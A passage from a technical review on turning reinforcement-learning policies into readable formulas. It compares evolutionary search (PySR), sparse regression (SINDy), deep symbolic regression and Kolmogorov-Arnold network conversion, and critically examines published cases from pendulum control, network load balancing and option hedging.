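A policy with four short formulas and one spline, shown as a plot, is still much easier to inspect than an MLP. The spline can be written exactly as one cubic polynomial for each grid interval. Its grid covers only the range of the data, so whoever deploys the controller should record that range and decide what happens when an input falls outside it.

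## Symbolic regression applied directly to the policy

Symbolic regression can fit a formula directly to the teacher's recorded actions, without a KAN. Converting the policy through a KAN is therefore worthwhile only if it produces shorter, more faithful or more repeatable formulas. None of the distillations below uses a KAN. Their teachers control a pendulum, a mobile-phone network, a stock-option hedge and an algebra program.

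### Evolutionary search

PySR, an open-source program by Miles Cranmer, is a widely used tool for symbolic regression. It stores each formula as an expression tree, in which the leaves are inputs and constants and the other nodes are operations. The number of nodes measures the formula's length. The pendulum formula of Cyranka and colleagues has 15 nodes, made up of seven operations, four constants and four inputs (counting $\sin\theta$ twice). The search works as follows:

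1. Create several populations of short random formulas.
2. Draw a few formulas from one population and pick the best, judged by error and length.
3. Change a copy of it. A mutation replaces an operation, alters a constant, or inserts or deletes a branch. A crossover swaps branches between two formulas.
4. Put the new formula in the place of the oldest one in the population.
5. At intervals, simplify the formulas and fit their constants with a numerical optimiser.
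6. Occasionally copy good formulas into other populations, and keep a record of the most accurate formula found at each length.

The fifth step matters because a formula with the right structure can fit poorly until its constants are right. For the pendulum, the term $+2\,\omega\cos\theta$ has the right form but the wrong sign, so including it worsens the fit. Once the optimiser changes the constant to about −2.1, the term improves the fit.

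The record from the sixth step forms a trade-off curve between error and length. By default, PySR considers the formulas whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest and picks the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{\Delta \ln(\text{error})}{\Delta\,\text{length}}$$

Each difference is between a formula and the next shorter one on the curve, so the score is high where a little extra length reduces the error a lot.

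Bunch, Ergür and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations*, used this procedure on an unusual policy. A Gröbner basis is a standard form into which algebra programs convert a system of polynomial equations in order to solve it. The amount of work depends heavily on how the program ranks the terms, and the agents set this ranking by giving each variable a weight. On more than 100 synthetic systems, they beat the usual default ranking about 95% of the time. Bunch and colleagues then fitted one formula to each of the three weights, with the exponents in the equations as inputs. Part of the trade-off curve for the first weight looks like this:

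| Length | Mean squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a constant) | 0.000842 | 0% |
| 9 | 0.000703 | 17% |
| 13 | 0.000564 | 33% |
| 16 | 0.000512 | 39% |
| 26 | 0.000442 | 48% |

The rule selected the formula with 13 nodes:

$$w_1 = 0.3285 + \frac{0.00562\,x_{15}}{0.4176 - (x_{42}-x_{21})\,x_1}$$

The formula for one of the three weights uses only four of more than 50 inputs, but it explains just a third of the variance in the data it was fitted to. The formulas for the other two weights have 37 and 40 nodes. On new systems, the three formulas together beat the default ranking in some cases and failed in others. Small decision trees also generalised poorly, although their training error was low.

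Bunch and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents' strategy is too complex for a simple formula. Their explanation is plausible, because the amount of computation required does jump abruptly as the weights change. But a hundred or so examples are few for a search over more than 50 inputs, and the weights the formula has to predict may be partly arbitrary. When they trained five agents with different seeds on one computer vision problem, the first weight ranged from 0.308 to 0.373, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Across the whole synthetic dataset, its standard deviation was only 0.029. If the agents for the synthetic systems varied as much from seed to seed, no formula could have predicted their weights well.

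### Sparse regression on a fixed library

SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, replaces the open-ended search with a fixed list of candidate terms. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced it in 2016 to find equations of motion from measurements. For a policy, it looks for coefficients $\xi_m$, most of them zero, such that

$$a(s) \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} \xi_m\,g_m(s)$$

where the $g_m$ are the terms in the library, for instance all products of the inputs up to a certain degree. The most common version takes these steps:

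1. Evaluate every term on every recorded state.
2. Find all the coefficients by least squares.
3. Set every coefficient smaller than a threshold to zero.
4. Refit the remaining ones, and repeat until no more terms drop out.

This is fast because the formula is linear in its coefficients, but the user must fix any constant inside a function, such as $b$ in $\sin(bx)$, before the fit. The threshold also makes the result depend on the units of the inputs. If $\omega$ runs from −8 to 8, $\omega^3$ reaches 512, and a coefficient of 0.005 contributes up to 2.56 to the torque, more than the motor's limit. A threshold of 0.01 would still delete the term, so the inputs need scaling first.

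In their Delft bachelor thesis, *Towards Sparse Hardware-Efficient Control of the DelFly*, Bakker and Mohammad (2025) used SINDy to look for a controller small enough for the DelFly, a flapping-wing robot that weighs tens of grams. Their main test used the pendulum as a stand-in for the robot and a network trained with PPO as the teacher. They compared a library of polynomials with a library of expressions of the form $(A+B)C+D$, which the arithmetic blocks of a configurable chip can compute in one step. They also compared the thresholding method above with constrained SR3, which fits a full set of coefficients and limits how far it may stray from a sparse copy.

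Before testing the formulas as controllers, they rounded each coefficient to a sum or difference of at most two powers of two, so that the chip could replace multiplications with simpler operations. For example, a coefficient of −2.70 became −2.50. The table gives the mean squared error of the torque before and after rounding, and the return over ten episodes.

| Policy | Terms | Error before | Error after | Return |
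|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | | | | −169 ± 109 |
| Polynomials, thresholding | 13 | 0.067 | 0.249 | −212 ± 143 |
| Polynomials, constrained SR3 | 56 | 0.023 | 0.693 | −182 ± 133 |
| Chip library, thresholding | 7 | 0.212 | 0.360 | −1,072 ± 232 |
| Chip library, constrained SR3 | 109 | 0.195 | 0.195 | −1,118 ± 113 |

Both polynomial formulas scored below the teacher, but ten episodes are too few to measure the gap. The teacher itself had averaged −119 in an earlier ten-episode test. The formulas from the chip library clearly failed. Bakker and Mohammad attribute this to the library's restricted form, which forces the products $AC$ and $BC$ to share a coefficient. Choosing among these formulas by their action error after rounding would have selected the one with the lowest return.

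In the formula with 13 terms, the largest coefficients belong to $\omega\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta\cos\theta$. The same products appear in the formula that Cyranka and colleagues found by evolutionary search, which suggests that both methods found a real feature of pendulum control. The coefficients aren't comparable, because the thesis scales its inputs. The formula with 56 terms isn't sparse. Three inputs have exactly 56 products up to the fifth degree, counting the constant, so the optimiser apparently removed none of them. Readers can't check the other formulas, because the appendix prints the same 13-term equation for all the variants, including those that should have 7, 56 or 109 terms.

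### Formulas written by a neural network

Deep symbolic regression, which Petersen and colleagues published in 2021, trains a neural network to propose formulas. The network writes a formula one symbol at a time, with each operation before its operands. For the pendulum term $c\,\omega\cos\theta$, the sequence is

$$\times,\ \times,\ c,\ \omega,\ \cos\theta$$

The first multiplication needs two operands, and the second supplies one of them but needs two of its own, which leaves three places to fill. The constant, the velocity and the cosine fill them, so the formula is complete. At each step the network outputs a probability for every permitted symbol and draws one. An optimiser then fits the constant $c$, and the formula receives a score such as

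$$R = \frac{1}{1+\text{mean squared error}}$$

An ordinary policy gradient would adjust the network to increase the average score of its formulas. But the user keeps only the best formula, so the average is the wrong target. A network that writes 950 useless formulas and 50 excellent ones is more valuable than one that writes 1,000 mediocre ones. The risk-seeking policy gradient therefore learns only from the best fraction $\varepsilon$ of each batch:

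$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(R(f)-R_\varepsilon\bigr)\,\nabla \ln p(f)\ \middle|\ R(f)\ge R_\varepsilon\right]$$

Here $p(f)$ is the probability that the network generates the formula $f$, and $R_\varepsilon$ is the score at the cut-off. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a batch of 1,000, only the best 50 formulas affect the update, and the further a formula's score exceeds the cut-off, the more it counts.

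Lu and colleagues used this method for the part of their mobile-phone controller that divides radio capacity among three classes of traffic. They allowed the four arithmetic operations, the logarithm and the exponential, and limited the depth of the expression tree. The inputs were four "concepts" between 0 and 1 that summarise 12 kinds of network measurement. One of the resulting formulas, slightly rearranged here, gives the score for traffic that can't tolerate delay:

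$$z = c_1\,(1.74 + 1.26\,c_1 + 0.62\,c_2) - 0.74\,c_3$$

where $c_1$ is the stress on this class of traffic, $c_2$ the load and $c_3$ the quality of the radio channel. With no load, the slope in $c_1$ rises from 1.74 at zero stress to 4.26 at full stress, so the controller reacts more and more strongly as conditions get worse. An engineer can read this directly. The whole policy isn't a closed-form expression in the measurements, however, because small neural networks compute the concepts.

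The full system kept 78% of the teacher's reward. A linear formula in the same four concepts kept 74%, so the nonlinear terms add only 4 points. An MLP in place of the formula kept 87%, so the use of formulas accounts for about 9 of the 22 points lost. When the search used the 12 raw measurements instead of the concepts, the share fell to 58%, although the formulas grew from 56 to 78 nodes. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the search running out of its budget with so many inputs. Removing the filters that correct unsafe actions from the full system lowered its share to 62%.

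### Imitating the teacher or searching for return

All the searches described so far score a formula by how closely it matches recorded outputs. A search can instead run each candidate as the controller and score it by its return. Lu and colleagues chose imitation because trial and error would have disrupted service on a live network. Imitation also requires less simulation, because it scores every candidate against the same table of recorded decisions. Running a pendulum formula for ten episodes takes 2,000 simulator steps, so scoring a million candidates by return would take two billion.

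*Optimal control via reinforcement learning with symbolic policy approximation* (Kubalík, Alibekov and Babuška, 2017), an early paper on symbolic policies, started from a learned value function rather than a neural actor. Kubalík and colleagues knew of no earlier use of symbolic regression to approximate a policy in reinforcement learning. Policies taken directly from the value function produced jerky control signals and left a steady error, so they used genetic programming, the family of evolutionary methods to which PySR belongs, to build a smooth formula from it. On a simulated robot arm with one joint, the formula performed at least as well as the original policy, with much smoother signals.

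Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2018), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, trained a model of the environment on recorded data, then used genetic programming to search for formulas with high return in that model. This avoided risking a real system during the search. On a car in a valley, a pole on a cart and a simulated industrial plant, the method gave better policies than genetic programming that imitated a neural controller. One likely reason is that a short formula can't copy the network everywhere. Imitation uses the formula's limited flexibility where the recorded actions vary most, which may not be where mistakes reduce the return most. But a search for return can also exploit errors in the model, so the winning formula needs to be tested on the real system or a separate simulator.

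Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined the formula-writing network with a search for return. They called the method deep symbolic policy. It has to overcome a difficulty with robots that have several motors, because a good formula for one motor earns a low return if the others move at random. Their solution, called anchoring, replaces a trained network one action dimension at a time:

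1. Train a neural network that controls all the motors.
2. Search for a formula for the first motor while the network controls the others, and keep the formula with the highest return.
3. Fix this formula, and search for one for the second motor while the network controls the rest.
4. Continue until formulas control every motor.

With three motors, the controller changes from $(\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3)$ to $(f_1,\pi_2,\pi_3)$, then to $(f_1,f_2,\pi_3)$ and finally to $(f_1,f_2,f_3)$. During the search for $f_1$, the network only supplies sensible actions for the other motors, and $f_1$ is not rewarded for resembling $\pi_1$. The number of searches grows in proportion to the number of motors, but the method is greedy, so a poor first formula limits the later ones. Across eight environments, the symbolic policies had a higher average normalised return than seven deep reinforcement-learning algorithms.

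The pendulum formula that divides by $\cos\theta$ came from this work, and a later section examines its robustness. Its average return is good, but it doesn't explain any particular network. Searching directly for formulas with high return therefore suits someone who only wants a short controller that works. Another option is to find a formula by imitation first and then improve its return.

### Fitting a correction to a known formula

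If a good formula already exists, symbolic regression can be used to fit only the difference between it and the teacher. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (Zernikov, 2026) does this for an agent that trades stock options. A call option is the right to buy something, here the S&P 500 stock index, at a fixed price. Its owner can offset part of the risk by selling the index short. The standard Black-Scholes formula gives the amount to sell per option, called the delta, which lies between 0 and 1.

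Zernikov trained TD3 agents with a reward that penalises daily losses but ignores the size of daily gains. They usually sold less of the index than Black-Scholes prescribes, by about 0.03 per option on average. This makes sense because a falling index often raises expected volatility, which supports the option's price and cushions the loss. The symbolic policy has the form

$$\Delta = \mathrm{clip}\bigl(\Delta_{\text{BS}} + g(m,\tau,\sigma),\,0,\,1\bigr)$$

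where $m$ is the forward price of the index (its current price adjusted for interest and dividends) divided by the option's fixed price, $\tau$ the time left and $\sigma$ the volatility implied by the option's market price. The search has to find only $g$. For 2016 it found

$$g = \sigma\,(e^m - 2.949)$$

With $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the correction is −0.046. It doubles if the volatility doubles, and it reaches zero at $m \approx 1.08$. A trader can see at once when the policy departs from the standard hedge and in which direction.

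For each test year from 2015 to 2023, Zernikov trained an agent on data ending two years earlier, used the year in between to select the agent and the formula, and then had both trade in the test year. He chose the shortest formula whose error in the selection year was within 10% of the lowest. The selected formulas had 3 to 19 nodes, with an average of 9.6. Choosing the most accurate formula instead would have raised the average length to 16.6 nodes and reduced the average test error only from 0.021 to 0.020.

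On average, the formulas earned a higher reward than the agents they were derived from. An episode lasts 21 trading days, and one without a losing day earns a reward of 6.3. The agents beat Black-Scholes by 0.53 and the formulas beat it by 1.13. The formulas earned significantly more than the agents in four of the years and significantly less in one. Part of the gain probably comes from the formulas not reproducing small irregularities in the networks. Smoothing the agents' corrections, without fitting a formula, raised their average reward by 0.14, and six of the nine selected formulas were fitted to smoothed corrections.

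The exception was 2022, when stock prices fell without the usual support from volatility. The agent earned 1.91 less than Black-Scholes, and the formula earned 0.48 less than the agent. The formula matched the agent most closely that year, with an average error of 0.012. The average error was largest in 2017, at 0.036, yet the formula earned more than the agent. Zernikov also tried separate formulas for three ranges of $m$ in 2022. This narrowed the gap to the agent to 0.25, but the formulas still earned over 2 less than Black-Scholes.

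The average correlation of 0.995 between the formulas' hedges and the agents' overstates how closely they match. Both sets of hedges include the Black-Scholes delta, which accounts for most of the variation, so even a formula with no correction to the delta would correlate highly with the agent. The average error of 0.021 is small for a delta between 0 and 1, but it is about two thirds of the agents' average correction. The formulas also omit one of the agents' inputs, the current holding. These tests have no trading costs, so a good hedge shouldn't depend on the holding, but the network's output may still depend on it.

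The same approach would suit many machines that already have a working linear controller. It would also work with a KAN fitted to the difference between the teacher's action and the known formula. The network would then not have to represent the clip or the formula's main interactions, so there would be fewer curves to convert.

### How the methods compare with KAN conversion

Direct symbolic regression has an advantage over KANs when inputs interact. Evolutionary search can form $\omega\cos\theta$ with one multiplication, and SINDy can include the product in its library. A KAN needs a multiplication node or a second layer that builds the product from squares, and either can leave the product in a form that is hard to recognise. KANs are more useful when it is unknown how the output depends on an input, since a person can look at the fitted curve before choosing a formula, or keep the spline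 instead.

KANs compare better with direct symbolic regression as the number of inputs grows. With the four arithmetic operations and leaves drawn from three inputs and a constant, there are about 176 million expression trees with five operations. With 12 inputs, there are about 208 billion. Many of these are equivalent, and the search never evaluates most of them, but the good ones become harder to find. For the same increase in inputs, a SINDy library of products up to the fifth degree grows from 56 to 6,188 terms. A KAN with five hidden nodes grows only from 20 curves to 65, and pruning can then remove inputs that don't matter. This is the strongest reason to try a KAN on a larger problem. The pruned KAN could also be used only to choose the inputs, with evolutionary search then finding the formula.

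SINDy needs by far the least computation. A fit with 56 terms and 20,000 rows is a small least-squares problem that an ordinary computer solves almost immediately. Evolutionary search and formula-writing networks have to score very many candidates, though the user can stop them at any time and keep the best formula so far. The greedy KAN conversion described earlier would take about 50,000 training steps for 20 curves. The amount of computation it needs is easier to predict, but it gives no complete formula until it has replaced the last spline.

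Direct search also controls the length of the whole formula, whereas KAN conversion chooses the formula for each curve separately. Each replacement $a\,g(bx+c)+d$ has four constants, so 20 curves produce 80 constants before simplification, and even six curves produce 24. The pendulum formula of Cyranka and colleagues has only four constants. Pruning and simplification reduce the difference, but a KAN has to be very small before its formula is about as short as one found by direct search.

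Repeatability is a problem for all these methods. Evolutionary search and networks that generate formulas make random choices, and a KAN's curves depend on its starting values. The hedging corrections, which ranged from $m - 1.045$ in 2017 to longer expressions with $\sqrt{\sigma}$ in 2020 and 2023, can't be used to measure the search's repeatability because each imitates a different agent. SINDy's usual thresholding method always gives the same answer for the same data and settings, but small changes in the data can change the answer when terms overlap. For the pendulum, $\omega = \omega\cos^2\theta + \omega\sin^2\theta$, so a library that contains all three terms can split the same damping between them in infinitely many ways.

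None of the four recent distillations compares its formulas with a converted KAN. Lu and colleagues mention a KAN-based controller for phone networks among related work, but they test their system against a decision tree and a knowledge graph. The benchmark on which Liu and colleagues' KANs came second to last measures how well methods recover known formulas and doesn't involve control policies. The formulas distilled from a load-balancing MLP come closer to a direct comparison, and the next section discusses them together with equations from a KAN.

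For a policy with a few meaningful inputs, evolutionary search is therefore the first choice, with SINDy as a quick check on whether a polynomial is enough. Anyone who converts a KAN already has the table of decisions that these methods need, so running a direct search on it takes little extra work and shows whether the KAN's formula is better than the one found directly.

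## Formulas published from Kolmogorov-Arnold policies

Published formulas from KAN controllers are rare. The most complete example is *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, in which Singh, Marouani and colleagues trained a KAN to divide a company's traffic between two network links, then converted it into a formula. They also distilled formulas from an MLP trained on the same task, which allows a rough comparison between KAN conversion and direct symbolic regression. All their results come from simulation. Evidence from other KAN controllers is much thinner, and some of it concerns controllers that did not come from reinforcement learning.

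### Two links and one decision

The company connects its branch offices to its headquarters over two links. One is a private MPLS connection managed by a carrier, with a capacity of 6 megabits per second. The other runs over the public Internet and has a capacity of 15 megabits per second. The Internet link also carries 5 to 8 megabits per second of background traffic, which the agent can measure only through the resulting delays and losses. The company's own demand oscillates between about 0.3 and 1.3 times the combined capacity, so no split of the traffic can avoid congestion at the highest peaks.

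Every two seconds the agent receives ten numbers that describe the last two seconds:

| Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\lambda$, $\Delta\lambda$ | total demand and its change, as fractions of the combined capacity |
| $\lambda_m$, $\lambda_i$ | demand on the MPLS and Internet links, as fractions of each link's capacity |
| $d_m$, $d_i$ | delay on each link, in seconds |
| $l_m$, $l_i$ | share of packets lost on each link |
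| $u_m$, $u_i$ | utilisation of each link |

The delays and losses enter the network multiplied by 10, which brings them into a range from 0 to about 1. The agent's single action is a target for the division of traffic:

$$a = 2\,\frac{n_m/C_m}{n_m/C_m + n_i/C_i} - 1$$

where $n_m$ and $n_i$ are the numbers of flows (separate data transfers) on the two links and $C_m$ and $C_i$ are the capacities. An action of 1 puts every flow on MPLS, and −1 puts every flow on the Internet. At 0, the flows follow the capacities, so 29% of them go to MPLS. This fixed proportional split also served as the baseline. Singh and colleagues divided by the capacities because the target otherwise drifted to its limits, where clipping hinders learning.

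Separate policies were trained for two rewards. The throughput reward penalises the average shortfall between the data rate each flow demanded and the rate it got. (The printed formula takes a maximum where a minimum would match the explanation, since a flow's demand can't be more than fully met.) The loss reward penalises the share of lost packets. Both rewards are scaled by the average demand, so that a busy episode doesn't look like bad control.

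The KAN actor has a single layer of ten curves, one per input. It adds their outputs, so the effect of one input can't depend on another, and clips the sum to the range −1 to 1. Training used PPO with an MLP critic and lasted 100,000 steps, or 2,000 episodes. The MLP actor used for comparison has two hidden layers of 64 units each and about 4,900 parameters.

### From ten curves to five inputs

Singh and colleagues fitted the curves by regression with a library of seven functions: $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$, the square root, the exponential, the logarithm and the hyperbolic tangent. They wanted monotonic functions, with which an increase in an input always pushes the action the same way, and left out sines and cosines. (The square is monotonic only on one side of zero.) They then dropped the inputs that contributed little. They add that reinforcement learning can tune the remaining coefficients, but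 don't state whether they tuned the printed ones. For the throughput reward they obtained (with the terms rearranged here)

$$a \approx 1.3 - 0.2\,\lambda - 0.4\,\lambda_i - \frac{(0.9\,\Delta\lambda+1)^2}{3} + \frac{3}{32}\,(10d_i+0.6)^2 - 0.94\,l_i$$

With every input at zero, the formula gives $1.3 - 0.333 + 0.034 \approx 1.0$, so the policy sends all traffic over MPLS when the network is idle. According to Singh and colleagues, the policy has learned that the Internet link may be carrying background traffic.

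Now suppose the network is badly congested. Total demand is 1.2 times the capacity and still rising, and the Internet link has a delay of 0.1 seconds and the highest loss that the paper mentions, about 0.15. (The other values are made up, but they lie within or close to the ranges in the study.)

| Input | Value | Change in $a$ from the idle network |
|---|---|---|
| Total demand $\lambda$ | 1.2 | −0.24 |
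| Change in demand $\Delta\lambda$ | 0.1 | −0.06 |
| Internet demand $\lambda_i$ | 1.2 | −0.48 |
| Internet delay $d_i$ | 0.1 s | +0.21 |
| Internet loss $l_i$ | 0.15 | −0.14 |

The target falls from 1.0 to 0.28, which sends 42% of the flows over MPLS.

The last row is odd because the policy sends more traffic to a link that loses packets. Singh and colleagues notice this but call the term negligible compared with the load, since losses stay close to zero. This is reasonable in light congestion, where a loss of 0.02 changes the target by only −0.02. But at a loss of 0.15, the term has more than twice the effect of the change in demand and two thirds the effect of the delay. Without the loss term, the target would be 0.42 and MPLS would carry 50% of the flows. They also call the delay term negligible compared with the load, but in this state it has nearly as much effect as total demand.

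The odd sign may not mean much by itself. Delay and loss tend to rise together when a queue overflows, and in this state their terms nearly cancel, leaving +0.07. A KAN trained mostly on such states learns the combined effect of delay and loss, but the data do little to determine how that effect should be divided between the two curves. Setting each curve to zero in turn and retraining, as *KAN 2.0* does for correlated inputs, would help show whether the sign is meaningful.

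The demand terms are ambiguous for a simpler reason. If the demands on the two links add up to the total, then $\lambda = (2\lambda_m + 5\lambda_i)/7$, and

$$-0.2\,\lambda - 0.4\,\lambda_i \approx -0.06\,\lambda_m - 0.54\,\lambda_i$$

The printed formula seems to ignore the MPLS link, while the rewritten one includes it, yet both describe the same controller.

The formula also reveals a feedback effect that the paper doesn't discuss and that would be much harder to find in the weights of an MLP. A lower target moves demand to the Internet link, and the term $-0.4\,\lambda_i$ then lowers the next target further. If the actual split keeps up with the target and demand equals capacity, about 23% of any change carries over to the next step near $a = 0$, and about 70% near $a = 1$. Because the share stays below 100%, the effect fades, but it makes the controller slower to reverse its decisions.

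### How much the curves matter

The squares in the throughput formula suggest curvature, but there is very little. The demand term expands to

$$\frac{(0.9\,\Delta\lambda+1)^2}{3} = 0.333 + 0.6\,\Delta\lambda + 0.27\,\Delta\lambda^2$$

and for a change of 0.1 the squared part contributes only 0.003. The delay term bends slightly more. For delays up to 0.1 seconds and changes in demand up to 0.1, the whole formula stays within 0.03 of

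$$a \approx 1.0 - 0.2\,\lambda - 0.6\,\Delta\lambda - 0.4\,\lambda_i + 2.1\,d_i - 0.94\,l_i$$

This is an ordinary linear controller, and it is easier to read than the original. The task may therefore not have needed a KAN. Singh and colleagues compared their policies with an MLP and the proportional split, but not with a linear policy trained in the same way.

Their KAN formula for the loss reward, also rearranged, uses four inputs:

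$$a \approx 1.9 - 0.4\,\lambda_i + 0.1\,u_i + \frac{10\,d_i}{3} - 1.1\left(1+\frac{2\Delta\lambda}{3}\right)^2$$

It gives 0.80 for an idle network and 0.60 in the congested state above if the Internet link is fully used ($u_i = 1$). This policy responds more than twice as strongly to rising demand as the throughput policy. Singh and colleagues write that Internet delay and utilisation shift the balance towards MPLS "slightly". Because the formula is additive, this description is easy to check term by term. In the congested state, those two terms add 0.43 to the target, almost cancelling the −0.48 from Internet demand.

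### The formulas distilled from the MLP

For the second method, Singh and colleagues recorded the decisions of the MLP policy and fitted formulas to them with deep symbolic regression. For the throughput reward they found

$$a \approx \frac{2.0 - 8\,\Delta\lambda - 20\,d_m - 10\,l_i}{\exp(\lambda_i - u_i)}$$

with the result clipped to the range from −1 to 1. For the loss reward they found

$$a \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{(11\,\Delta\lambda + 10\,l_i)^2}{4}\right)$$

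Both distilled formulas are shorter than their KAN counterparts. Excluding the scaling of the inputs, the KAN formulas contain nine and seven constants, while the distilled ones contain four and three. Singh and colleagues report that distillation sometimes produced counterintuitive formulas that were relatively hard to interpret, and that they printed the best ones.

Under the first formula, the policy sends more traffic to the Internet as demand there exceeds the link's utilisation by a wider margin, but only while the numerator is positive. Singh and colleagues describe the effect without this condition. If the numerator is 0.5, raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 lowers the target from 0.50 to 0.30. If the numerator is −0.5, the same change raises the target from −0.50 to −0.30, so more traffic goes to MPLS. An MPLS delay of 0.1 seconds is enough to bring the numerator down to zero, so the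 effect can reverse just when the network becomes congested.

The second formula has only two inputs and always gives a positive target, so MPLS always receives more than its proportional share. Because of the square, a rise in demand of 0.1 and a fall of 0.1 both give a target of 0.74 when there are no losses. When demand falls by 0.1, losses of up to 0.11 push traffic back towards MPLS. These cases contradict Singh and colleagues' explanation that rising demand or rising losses send more traffic to the Internet. A library of monotonic functions therefore doesn't guarantee a monotonic formula, because the sum inside the square can change sign.

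Under both distilled formulas, as under the KAN's throughput formula, more traffic can go to the Internet when that link loses packets. In these two formulas, the sign of the loss term can't come from a trade-off with the Internet delay, since neither contains that delay. Singh and colleagues suggest that many senders slow down after heavy losses, and new flows can then take the spare capacity before the background traffic does. They add that the measurements lag behind events, so an odd formula may also indicate a poor input. The first explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report a simple test of it, which would be to delete the loss term and measure the return again.

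### The same state, different actions

The next table shows the results of all four formulas for three states. In the idle state, every input is zero. In the busy state, demand is steady and equal to capacity, the delay on each link is 0.05 seconds, and the Internet loss is 0.03. The congested state is the one used above, with an MPLS delay of 0.1 seconds as well. The Internet link is fully used in the busy and congested states.

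| Formula | Idle | Busy | Congested |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN, throughput reward | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Distilled, throughput reward | 1.00 | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| KAN, loss reward | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Distilled, loss reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

For the throughput reward, the two formulas agree when the network is idle and differ moderately when it is busy. In the congested state, the KAN formula sends 42% of the flows over MPLS, while the distilled formula sends none. The formulas come from two different policies, so this difference doesn't show that either conversion failed. How often either controller would encounter such a state is also unknown.

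The returns show almost none of this difference. Singh and colleagues ran each policy for 100 episodes and report these means and standard deviations, where values closer to zero are better:

| Policy | Throughput reward | Loss reward |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | −6.28 ± 1.79 | −13.13 ± 3.49 |
| KAN | −6.27 ± 1.66 | −13.28 ± 3.13 |
| Formula from the KAN | −6.313 ± 1.65 | −13.56 ± 3.37 |
| Formula from the MLP | −6.29 ± 1.80 | −13.35 ± 3.28 |

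With 100 episodes, the standard error of each mean is about a tenth of the standard deviation, or roughly 0.17 for the throughput reward and 0.33 for the loss reward. The four throughput results are therefore indistinguishable. The largest gap for the loss reward, between the MLP and the formula from the KAN, is 0.43, or about 3%, which is also within the noise. But if the episodes were independent, the data would also be compatible with a true drop in reward of about 10%. Running every policy on identical traffic and comparing the results episode by episode would measure the difference more precisely.

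The similar returns are good evidence that both conversions kept the average performance on this traffic, but they don't show that a formula chooses the same action as its source at the same moment. Singh and colleagues did not report action agreement, either as an average error between the targets or as a share of matching decisions. They did compare the distributions of throughput, loss and delay, which is more informative than comparing mean returns, and found that the formulas stay very close to the policies they came from. Still, two controllers can lose the same number of packets overall but at different times. Singh and colleagues could have measured action agreement with little extra work by feeding the recorded states from the 5,000-step evaluation to both the network and its formula.

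The returns may also be similar because the action has a limited effect on them. When demand far exceeds capacity, packets are lost however the controller divides the traffic. The table of returns leaves out the proportional split, so it doesn't show how much worse a simple rule would do. In the distributions, the best trained policies had no packet loss in around 30% of steps, compared with 22% for the proportional split, and they reached a throughput score of at least 0.8 in about 20% more of the steps. The choice of action therefore matters, though probably not in every state.

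### CartPole and a thesis from Stockholm

The closest candidate for a second case is Michele Antonio D'Alto's 2025 thesis at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. According to a one-sentence summary in Riehl and colleagues' review of earlier work, KAN agents trained with PPO matched MLPs on CartPole and on the control of a radio access network while using far fewer parameters, and could be converted into sparse symbolic policies. Riehl and colleagues give no formulas, term counts or returns, and do not make clear whether the formulas also matched the MLPs or only the KANs did.

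On CartPole, a sparse formula would not be surprising. *ReShap* (2026), which introduces a method of extracting policies without KANs, prints linear rules for three CartPole agents. An earlier method called SILVER produced them from the agents' recorded decisions and from SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a decision. The rule for an agent trained with PPO is

$$f = -0.193\,x - 0.523\,\dot x - \theta - \dot\theta + 0.0014$$

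and the one for an agent trained with DQN, a form of Q-learning, is

$$f = -0.5\,x - 0.687\,\dot x - 1.09\,\theta - \dot\theta - 0.018$$

Here $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark velocities. The rule pushes the cart one way when $f$ is positive and the other way when it is negative. The baseline for a KAN formula on CartPole is therefore a rule with four coefficients and a small constant.

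The two rules look alike but can push the cart in opposite directions. For example, when the cart is stationary 1 unit to the right of the centre, and the pole leans left by 0.15 radians and is falling left at 0.15 radians per second, the PPO rule gives +0.11 and the DQN rule gives −0.20. The DQN rule gives more weight to the cart's position and lets the pole lean further before it reacts, since a cart has to tilt the pole towards the centre to return there. Both agents may well balance the pole anyway.

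An open-source project has a web demonstration that distils a trained policy into a KAN and then into a formula. Anyone can run it, so it is a useful starting point for experiments. It shows that the steps can be automated, but not how well the extracted formulas control anything, because the documentation gives no returns or agreement figures for them.

### Feedback laws from aerospace

Two abstracts from aerospace engineering describe related methods that don't start from an RL policy. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Nonlinear Control via Kolmogorov–Arnold Decomposition*, researchers at the University of Strathclyde and La Sapienza in Rome first computed optimal trajectories for several nonlinear systems. An optimal trajectory is a schedule of control inputs for one starting point, so it can't respond to disturbances. They then looked for a feedback law that would reproduce these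 schedules, meaning a formula that maps the current state to a control input. They used two methods, genetic programming and a Kolmogorov-Arnold decomposition into one-variable functions.

The abstract reports performance comparable to the optimal solutions on textbook problems and describes tests on a nonlinear aircraft model. It claims that the KAN form was more readable than direct symbolic regression and worked better on larger problems, which would support the main argument for trying a KAN when a policy has many inputs. But the abstract contains no formulas or measurements, and it describes the closed-loop tests as initial and the robustness analysis as limited. Optimal trajectories, like the recordings used in behavioural cloning, also contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

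*KAN-based analytic expression inversion for three-dimensional impact angle and time control guidance* (2026) applies a KAN to missile guidance. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology started from a known guidance law with adjustable correction terms and used a KAN to derive analytical expressions from flight data. They then tuned the constants by imitation learning, which rewards the controller for behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from recorded examples. The abstract reports accurate guidance in scenarios outside the training data, but only in simulation. Because the tuning changes the constants after the conversion, the final law may no longer match the original KAN.

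## Measuring how closely a formula follows the original policy

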